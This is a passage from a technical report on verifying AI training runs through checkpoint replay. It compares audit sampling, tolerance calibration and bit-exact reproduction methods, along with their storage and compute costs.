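Shorter segments are better for catching a continuous stretch of tampering because the draws cover more separate parts of the run. They also give honest numerical error less time to grow, so the tolerance can be tighter. If only one step was altered, shorter segments don't make it more likely to be drawn, but they may make it easier to detect once drawn.

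The time it takes to load a checkpoint affects how far apart to space them. When Xia and colleagues replayed fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model, restoring a checkpoint took about 0.1 seconds and each replayed step took about 3.6 seconds. Their checkpoints contained only a small set of added weights, whereas a full 84 GB checkpoint would take 84 seconds to read at 1 GB per second.

Checking chosen steps instead of whole segments adds work too, because the verifier has to replay everything from the last checkpoint to reach each chosen step. In one audit with a checkpoint every five steps, the verifier visited eight chosen steps but replayed 34 steps before finding a false report.

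### OVIG's storage and computation costs

Su and colleagues calculated how much time, storage and data transfer *OVIG* would need for a fine-tuning run of a million steps, using time measurements from one RTX 4090 GPU. Lengthening the interval between checkpoints from 1 step to 2,000 reduced the provider's storage from 90.60 TiB to 46.48 GiB, a factor of about 1,996. The factor is slightly below 2,000 because 500 segments have 501 endpoints. With 5% of the segments audited, the expected data sent to each member of the auditing committee fell from 8.83 TiB to 4.53 GiB.

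Each of these checkpoints takes only about 100 MB because the run trained just 24.9 million parameters and used plain gradient descent, which has no optimizer state. Saving 501 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Adam would take about 42 TB, although the interval between checkpoints would reduce storage by the same factor as in this run.

The table shows total computation, including a five-member committee's replays, as a multiple of the cost of training without verification:

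| Share of segments audited | k = 1 | k = 100 | k = 500 | k = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.21 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| 5% | 16.47 | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.14 |
| 10% | 26.80 | 1.53 | 1.32 | 1.28 |

At k = 2,000 and a 5% audit rate, verification adds 14.3%. Most of the saving from longer intervals comes before k reaches 100. At k = 1, extrapolating to an audit rate of zero gives a total of about 6.1, so committing to the state after every step takes about five times as much work as the training itself.

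The 14.3% excludes calibration, which Su and colleagues treat as a one-time overhead. It also depends on how fast the committee works. If all five members replay every chosen segment, they repeat 25% as many steps as the original run. The added overhead could then be below 25% only if a replayed step took less time than a step in the baseline.

A 5% audit at k = 2,000 checks 25 randomly drawn segments. If a tenth of all segments were false, the audit would find at least one of them about 93% of the time, but it would find a single altered segment only 5% of the time. *OVIG* relies partly on financial penalties to make up for this. Su and colleagues calculate that the provider would need to deposit about $493 at a 5% audit rate and $2,436 at 1%. A penalty of that size might not deter a developer who gains a great deal from one successful change.

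### Uneven spacing

Developers could save checkpoints more often when errors grow fastest and less often at other times. The evidence for saving more often early in training is fairly strong. Image networks were most sensitive near the start, and Su and colleagues found larger honest errors early in fine-tuning. If the developer of the 7-billion-parameter model saved every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps and every 1,000 steps after that, the run would need 190 checkpoints, or 16 TB, compared with 84 TB for saving every 100 steps throughout.

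A similar argument supports closely spaced checkpoints at high learning rates, because overshooting grows with the learning rate. The direct evidence is weaker. Jia and colleagues saw little effect at ordinary rates, though their 12-step segments may have been too short to show slower growth.

Placing checkpoints close together only early in training would also not protect against a later sensitive period. Liu and colleagues' small language model had such a period, and its timing varied with the seed.

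Uneven spacing also makes random sampling less likely to catch fabricated steps where checkpoints are sparse. In the example with 190 checkpoints, replacing the first 10,000 steps with fabricated ones would make 100 segments false, and a verifier drawing 19 at random would almost certainly find one. Fabricating 10,000 steps later in the run would make as few as ten segments false, which would lower the chance of finding one to about 66%. A dishonest developer who knew the schedule would choose the later steps. The verifier could respond by drawing more segments from the sparse part, but would then have to replay more steps.

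The verifier and developer should also agree on the checkpoint schedule before training starts, or at least on the rule for changing it. Otherwise, the developer could leave a long gap around a stretch of training it wanted to hide.

### Pilot replays

A verifier can estimate how fast honest error grows by replaying a few stretches of training before choosing the checkpoint interval. For example, it can load the same checkpoint on two machines, run the same batches on both, and record the distance between the two sets of weights as training continues. The verifier runs both replays, so the result doesn't depend on whether the developer's next checkpoint is genuine. The two machines should differ from each other as much as the developer's hardware will differ from the verifier's.

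Comparing the error after k steps with the error after 2k steps helps identify how the error grows. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the total error by about 1.4 if the errors at each step are independent, and by 2 if they add steadily. If every step introduces an equal error that then grows exponentially at rate λ per step, the factor is e^(λk) + 1, which increases with k. At λ = 0.01, the total error becomes 3.7 times as large between steps 100 and 200, and 8.4 times as large between steps 200 and 400.

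Su and colleagues suggest calibrating on about five segments of the intended length, or 10,000 steps in total at k = 2,000. This is safer than assuming a growth law, but calibrating only early in training can miss a later sensitive period. Calibrating at several points would reduce this risk, although the later calibrations would have to wait until the developer had checkpoints from those stages.

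A full reference run covers every stage but takes much more computation. Verification in *SciCheck* took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model once, mostly because the verifier trained a reference model. That is feasible for a network with 500,000 parameters, but a regulator could hardly repeat a frontier developer's largest run to choose a checkpoint interval.

### Frontier-scale runs

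Replaying a single segment of a frontier model's training run can take thousands of GPU-hours. *Checkmate* gives the example of training Llama 3 405B on 16,000 GPUs with a checkpoint every 30 minutes, where a failure wastes 4,096 GPU-hours on average. That is half an interval's work, so replaying a whole interval would take about 8,200 GPU-hours. If 10% of segments were fabricated, replaying 29 chosen at random would catch at least one with 95% probability, but would take about 240,000 GPU-hours. Each checkpoint would need about 4.9 TB of storage at 12 bytes per parameter.

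A verifier with fewer GPUs would also have to divide the model and batches differently, which can increase honest error. No one has published measurements of how fast that error grows during a frontier pretraining run, so the formulas can't yet give a reliable checkpoint interval for such a run. Su and colleagues' cost figures come from fine-tuning 24.9 million parameters. Donaghy and colleagues' pretraining run is closer to the intended use, but their 1.61-billion-parameter model is about 250 times smaller than Llama 3 405B. Their run also used exact arithmetic, which avoids the problem of choosing a tolerance.

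How much overhead developers would accept is also uncertain. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* argues that they would accept 1% much more readily than 20%, and *OVIG*'s 14.3% is closer to the upper figure. Auditing 1% of the segments would lower the overhead to 3.1%. But with k = 2,000, the auditor would then check only five segments in a million-step run, and would have about a 41% chance of catching a run in which a tenth of the segments are false.

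## Reducing numerical noise compared with removing it

The longest safe checkpoint interval depends partly on the size of each step's rounding error. A developer could therefore try to lengthen the interval by reducing those errors, using higher precision or software that repeats some operations exactly. How much this helps depends on how much training enlarges the remaining errors. Removing every error has a different effect because none remain for training to enlarge.

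### The return on smaller errors

If differences grow exponentially at a rate of λ per step, an error that starts a hundred times smaller reaches any given size ln(100)/λ steps later. That is about 14 steps at 0.33, the rate Danovski and colleagues measured, and 460 steps at 0.01. The table again assumes that one step's error starts at a ten-thousandth of the tolerance, then makes that error a hundred times smaller:

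| Growth of the error | Longest interval | With a hundredth of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Steady addition | 10,000 steps | 1 million steps |
| Independent errors | 100 million steps | 1 trillion steps |
| Exponential, λ = 0.01 | about 460 steps | about 920 steps |
| Exponential, λ = 0.33 | about 25 steps | about 39 steps |

When errors add steadily, reducing each error by some factor lengthens the interval by the same factor. If the errors are independent, the interval lengthens by the square of that factor, because their total over k steps grows only as √k.

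In all these formulas, the interval depends on the ratio of the tolerance to the error. Cutting the error a hundredfold therefore lengthens the interval as much as loosening the tolerance a hundredfold, but it doesn't allow a dishonest developer larger deviations.

A verifier can also keep the same interval and tighten the tolerance. While the difference between two honest runs is small, its size after k steps is proportional to the error added at each step, whatever the growth rate. Reducing the noise by a factor of 100 therefore allows a tolerance 100 times tighter, even if differences grow exponentially. This benefit disappears once differences reach their maximum size, as they can in a replay of a whole run.

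### Higher precision and partly deterministic software

Float64 numbers have 52 fraction bits, compared with 23 in float32, so their rounding errors are about 540 million times smaller. If differences grow exponentially, this delays divergence by about 61 steps at a growth rate of 0.33 per step, 2,000 steps at 0.01 and 20,000 steps at 0.001. A delay of 100,000 steps would require a growth rate of about 0.0002 or less.

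These figures assume smooth growth. Where differences grow in jumps, as they can with ReLU, higher precision makes the jumps rarer but no smaller. Similarly, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, methods that calculate in float32 to suppress differences in inference remain "only statistically reproducible" because the order of addition still varies.

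Making only some operations repeatable has a similarly limited effect. If one operation contributes 99% of the variance of each step's error, replacing it with a deterministic version reduces the typical error only tenfold. That delays divergence by 230 steps at a growth rate of 0.01 and by 7 steps at 0.33. In the original proof-of-learning experiments, deterministic operations cut one network's whole-run error by about 40% and had no effect on the other's.

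Donaghy and colleagues use "determinism" to mean exact repetition on one machine and "reproducibility" to mean bit-identical results on different hardware. PyTorch's deterministic mode offers only determinism, because its guarantee covers one software release on one platform, as Yang and colleagues note.

Random numbers can differ between chips too. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh found that several GPU types given the same PyTorch seed drew the same numbers for requests of up to 40,960, but one type began to differ at 40,961. The cause was how the chips divided large requests among parallel processors. If the numbers decide which neurons a training step switches off, such a mismatch is far larger than a rounding error. The researchers avoided it by drawing long lists in shorter pieces.

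### Replay without an initial difference

If a replay starts from an exact checkpoint and every operation produces the same bits as in the original run, the difference between the runs stays at zero, no matter how fast a nonzero difference would grow. The tolerance can then be zero at any checkpoint interval.

Exact replay also reduces how much the developer has to store. A verifier can compare 32-byte hashes instead of full sets of weights, which doesn't work when honest results differ in even one bit. The developer can therefore delete most checkpoints, keep their hashes, and regenerate any checkpoint the verifier asks for. In the earlier example of a 7-billion-parameter model, the 1,000 checkpoints from a 100,000-step run took up 84 TB, while their hashes take up 32 KB. If the developer keeps every hundredth checkpoint in full, storage falls to about 840 GB, but regenerating a deleted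 one can take up to 9,900 training steps.

Making noise rare does not provide these advantages. If each step has a 0.1% chance of producing a different bit somewhere, an honest replay matches exactly about 90% of the time over 100 steps, 37% over 1,000 steps, and almost never over 10,000 steps. A verifier that requires an exact match would reject many honest segments, and training starts to enlarge the difference after a single mismatch.

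### Whether training exposes a small deviation

The growth of small differences can help a verifier whose replay is exact. If a developer alters one step and trains honestly afterwards, there is no numerical noise to hide the change, so one different bit at the end of the segment is enough to reveal it. When training enlarges differences, the change is more likely to last until the end of the segment and to spread to other weights.

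This matters most when the verifier's record is less precise than the arithmetic used in training. In Chang and colleagues' reruns, the difference grew large enough within 26 steps to appear even in a loss recorded to four digits.

A period of contraction could instead erase a deviation. Multiplying a difference by 0.9 at each step never brings it to zero in exact arithmetic, but rounding can. Suppose two copies of a weight are adjacent float32 numbers, and a step leaves them 0.9 of the original gap apart before rounding. They then round to the same number about one time in ten, depending on where they fall. The deviation vanishes only if every altered weight and every altered number in the optimizer state merges in this way. That seems unlikely in a large network, where differences in many directions neither shrink nor grow, but the perturbation experiments measured distances and did not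 test for it.

Rounding can also absorb a change immediately. Donaghy and colleagues' *Open-1B* stores its weights in bfloat16, so a small change to an update often leaves the stored weight unchanged. The change may still alter Adam's running averages, which *Open-1B* keeps and hashes in float32. Its average of squared gradients retains 95% of its old value at each step. If that average is off by one part in a thousand, the error shrinks to about six parts in a million after 100 steps, which is still about a hundred times the size of a float32 rounding error. A hash of the weights alone could therefore miss a deviation that a hash of the full state would reveal.

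If a deviation does vanish from the whole state, it can't affect later training or the final model. But the training record is still false, which matters to a verifier who wants to know what data the developer used. Hashing the state after every step, as *Open-1B*'s developers did, catches a deviation that disappears before the end of the segment, as long as it altered the state after at least one step.

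### A log of rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues' 2024 scheme makes two GPU types produce the same model without forcing them to add numbers in the same order. Deterministic settings let the team repeat a run exactly on one type of GPU, but the same seed, software and settings led to different models across three Nvidia types, the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti.

Their solution starts by calculating in float64 and rounding every layer's output to float32, in both the forward and backward passes. The GPUs' results differ only in the last few float64 digits, so the rounded values nearly always match. They can differ when a value falls almost exactly halfway between two float32 numbers, because one GPU can round up and the other down. When the team used rounding alone, these mismatches still made the runs diverge.

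The developer therefore records rounding decisions for an auditor to follow:

1. For each value, the developer's program logs "up", "down" or "ignore".
2. The auditor repeats the training on another GPU. If the log gives a direction and the auditor's value would round the other way, the auditor follows the log.
3. Both sides hash the weights every k steps and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each entry is a hash of the entries below it. If the single hash at the top matches, so do all the saved states.
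4. If it doesn't match, they work down the tree to a pair of consecutive checkpoints where the first agrees and the second doesn't. With 100,000 checkpoints, this takes about 17 comparisons.

The "ignore" entries prevent a different mistake, in which the auditor copies a rounding direction that is wrong for their own value. For example, measured in gaps between float32 numbers, the developer might get 0.9999999 and the auditor 1.0000001. Both should round to 1, but an auditor who copied the developer's "up" would get 2. The program therefore logs a direction only when a value is far enough from the number it rounds to, and "ignore" otherwise.

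The team tested the scheme by training a ResNet-50 with 23 million parameters from random weights on CIFAR-10, reaching 90.7% accuracy over 100 epochs. They also tested it by fine-tuning GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare for one epoch, or about 2,100 steps. For every pairing of the three GPU types, the auditor reproduced the developer's float32 weights exactly.

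| Per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed rounding log | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Developer's time with the log | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's time with the log | 31 s | 13.5 s |

The developer's training thus takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. The paper doesn't state the baseline's number format. If the baseline also used float64, these ratios leave out the extra time that the higher precision takes.

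Srivastava and colleagues calculate that storing GPT-2's weights at every step, as proof-of-learning would with k = 1, takes over 140 times as much space as the log. Storing a checkpoint only every 140 steps would therefore take about as much space as the log. For the ResNet-50, each step's log is about as large as the model's float32 weights (about 92 MB), so a full run of roughly 78,000 steps would produce 7.5 TB of logs.

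Auditors used very little of this information. They had to correct 25 values per step for the ResNet-50 and 21 for GPT-2, at most nine in every 100 million logged values. Rounding to fewer bits reduced the number further:

| Fraction bits kept | Corrections per step, ResNet-50 | Corrections per step, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 (float32) | 25 | 21 |
| 22 | 12 | 3 |
| 21 | 5 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
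| 19 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 | 0 | 0 |

With 18 bits or fewer, the GPUs produced matching results without the log. The rounding removed the small differences between honest runs, but it could also remove a small deliberate change. Accuracy stayed the same and the test loss hardly changed, but training took longer.

It is less certain that heavy rounding could replace the log in a long run. Dropping a bit doubles the gap between rounded values, which should roughly halve the share of values near a midpoint, and the first four ResNet-50 figures fit this. The same rule predicts about 0.8 corrections per step at 18 bits. The measured average was zero, but over a limited number of steps that doesn't rule out an occasional mismatch, and one uncorrected mismatch is enough to start a divergence.

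The log also gives a dishonest developer some influence. If n values fall close to a midpoint on the auditor's GPU, the developer could choose among 2ⁿ combinations of rounding decisions and keep the one that leads to the most useful model. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the developer can't plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, because every candidate still comes from the declared data and settings. However, the correction rule does not check that the auditor's own value is near a midpoint, so a false entry could move almost any value by one float32 gap. An auditor could add that check.

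To support their argument, the researchers compared ten pairs of models trained on different GPU types with ten pairs trained on different data orders. The GPU pairs ended 1.1 apart in L2 distance and the data-order pairs 133.2 apart. Hardware noise caused less than 1% as much divergence as changing the data order, a far smaller share than in most of the image experiments and in Chang and colleagues' pretraining reruns. They do not say which training task these pairs came from.

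### Bit-identical training of language models in 2026

Recent exact replays cover larger models and differ in how much the hardware and software can change between the original run and the replay. The most restrictive condition is using the same type of GPU and the same software. Xia and colleagues replayed training exactly under this condition for 900 steps each on a 7-billion- and an 8-billion-parameter model and 300 steps on a 14-billion-parameter model, training only small sets of added weights. The 14-billion-parameter replay covered 60 checkpoint intervals of five steps each, which confirms that the noise was zero in those steps but doesn't test a long uninterrupted replay.

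*Open-1B* is the longest of these runs, with 80,957 steps of pretraining on 48 H100 GPUs. To get identical bits on Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors, its software fixes the order of every sum and generates each random number from the seed and the number's position. Restarts divided the run into seven segments. After each restart, Donaghy and colleagues compared hashes for the steps that the new segment repeated, which confirmed that the restart was exact. They did not replay the whole run, and their audit tool checks single steps so that many volunteers can share the work.

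*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) removes the effect of addition order instead of fixing the order. It uses training in MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scale. Products of these numbers are whole multiples of a common small unit. If the absolute values of all the products in a sum add up to less than 2²⁴ units, float32 can add them in any order without rounding. In one test, 99.2% of matrix multiplication outputs met this condition. *CertiSum* checks this condition during training and uses slower exact methods where the check fails or would rarely succeed.

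The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on AMD and Nvidia GPUs, using one GPU and then four. The losses, the fingerprints taken at every step, and the final weights and optimizer state all matched bit for bit. With the manufacturers' usual 4-bit operations, the losses differed from the first step, by a median of about 1% and at most 20%. Because this gap existed before any training, it doesn't measure how fast differences grow.

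Another test changed the number of GPUs, or the way they shared the work, every 40 steps. *CertiSum* still matched an uninterrupted run on one GPU. A version without exact sums matched that run for the first 40 steps, but then its loss differed by up to 4.2%. That version had repeated its own results exactly on one GPU, so being deterministic in one setup did not guarantee the same results when the layout changed.

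Low precision thus makes each mismatch in a replay larger. When Rhyner and colleagues spread a model over four GPUs instead of two, without training it further, 18 times as many of its predicted tokens changed in ordinary MXFP4 as in bfloat16. But the coarseness of low-precision numbers also makes exact sums possible. *Open-1B* benefits from a similar property, because much of its arithmetic multiplies 8-bit whole numbers and adds the products as 32-bit whole numbers, which involves no rounding.

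### The cost of exact and tolerance-based replay

Tolerance-based replay lets developers keep their existing hardware and fast software, and lets the verifier use a different type of GPU. Su and colleagues argue that exact replay is difficult to deploy because chips, programs and number formats vary so much. Exact replay needs no calibration and rules out the small deviations that a tolerance would accept, but it slows every training step, even if the verifier checks only a few segments.

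The reported costs vary widely:

| Method | What can change without changing the bits | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic operations (Xia and colleagues) | Nothing: same GPU type and software | 13% to 77% more time per step |
| Rounding log (Srivastava and colleagues) | GPU type, among three tested | 1.2 to 1.4 times the developer's training time |
| *CertiSum* | GPU maker, number of GPUs, division of work | 12% to 77% more time than inexact MXFP4 |
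| *Open-1B* | Nvidia GPU, Apple GPU or ordinary processor | 5.2 to 6.8 times the time of standard bfloat16 training |
| *OVIG* | Bits may differ within calibrated limits | 14.3% more computation, including a 5% audit |

These figures aren't directly comparable because they have different baselines and *OVIG*'s leaves out calibration. *CertiSum* was usually at least as fast as ordinary bfloat16 training when batches were large, so switching to it from bfloat16 might not slow training.

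Some of the slowdown from determinism comes from attention. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic mode can reduce the speed of attention by up to 37.9%, and recovers part of the loss by scheduling the work better. In Xia and colleagues' tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, deterministic operations added 13% to the time for each step with texts of 512 tokens and 50% with texts of 2,048. Rhyner and colleagues cite a much lower overhead of 2% for Megatron Core, Nvidia's training software, when the hardware and the division of work stay the same.

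Su and colleagues calculate that *OVIG* adds 4.75 times less computation than a deterministic-replay method and needs about 1,149 times less storage and data transfer. The storage figure can't apply to exact replay in general, because if the operations give identical bits, the developer needs no rounding log and can space checkpoints as far apart as *OVIG* does.

Verifiers could take on more of the work themselves. *Hawkeye* (2026), a later project involving Srivastava and Boneh, is designed to reproduce the matrix multiplications of particular GPUs exactly on an ordinary processor. An auditor could then reproduce the developer's normal arithmetic instead of asking the developer to train more slowly. But matrix multiplication is only part of a training step, and the auditor would also have to reproduce the order in which separate GPUs combined their results.

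Some large developers already have their own reasons to make training exactly reproducible. Yang and colleagues describe the software that trained DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, as deterministic from end to end. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) describes a system that finds faults in language-model training by locating the first operation where two runs' bits differ. The technology company ByteDance has used it to diagnose more than twenty problems, including hardware errors that silently corrupted the results. Such an error could also make an honest developer's run fail an exact replay, so a verifier that tolerates no numerical differences would need a way to tell a hardware fault from a deliberate change.
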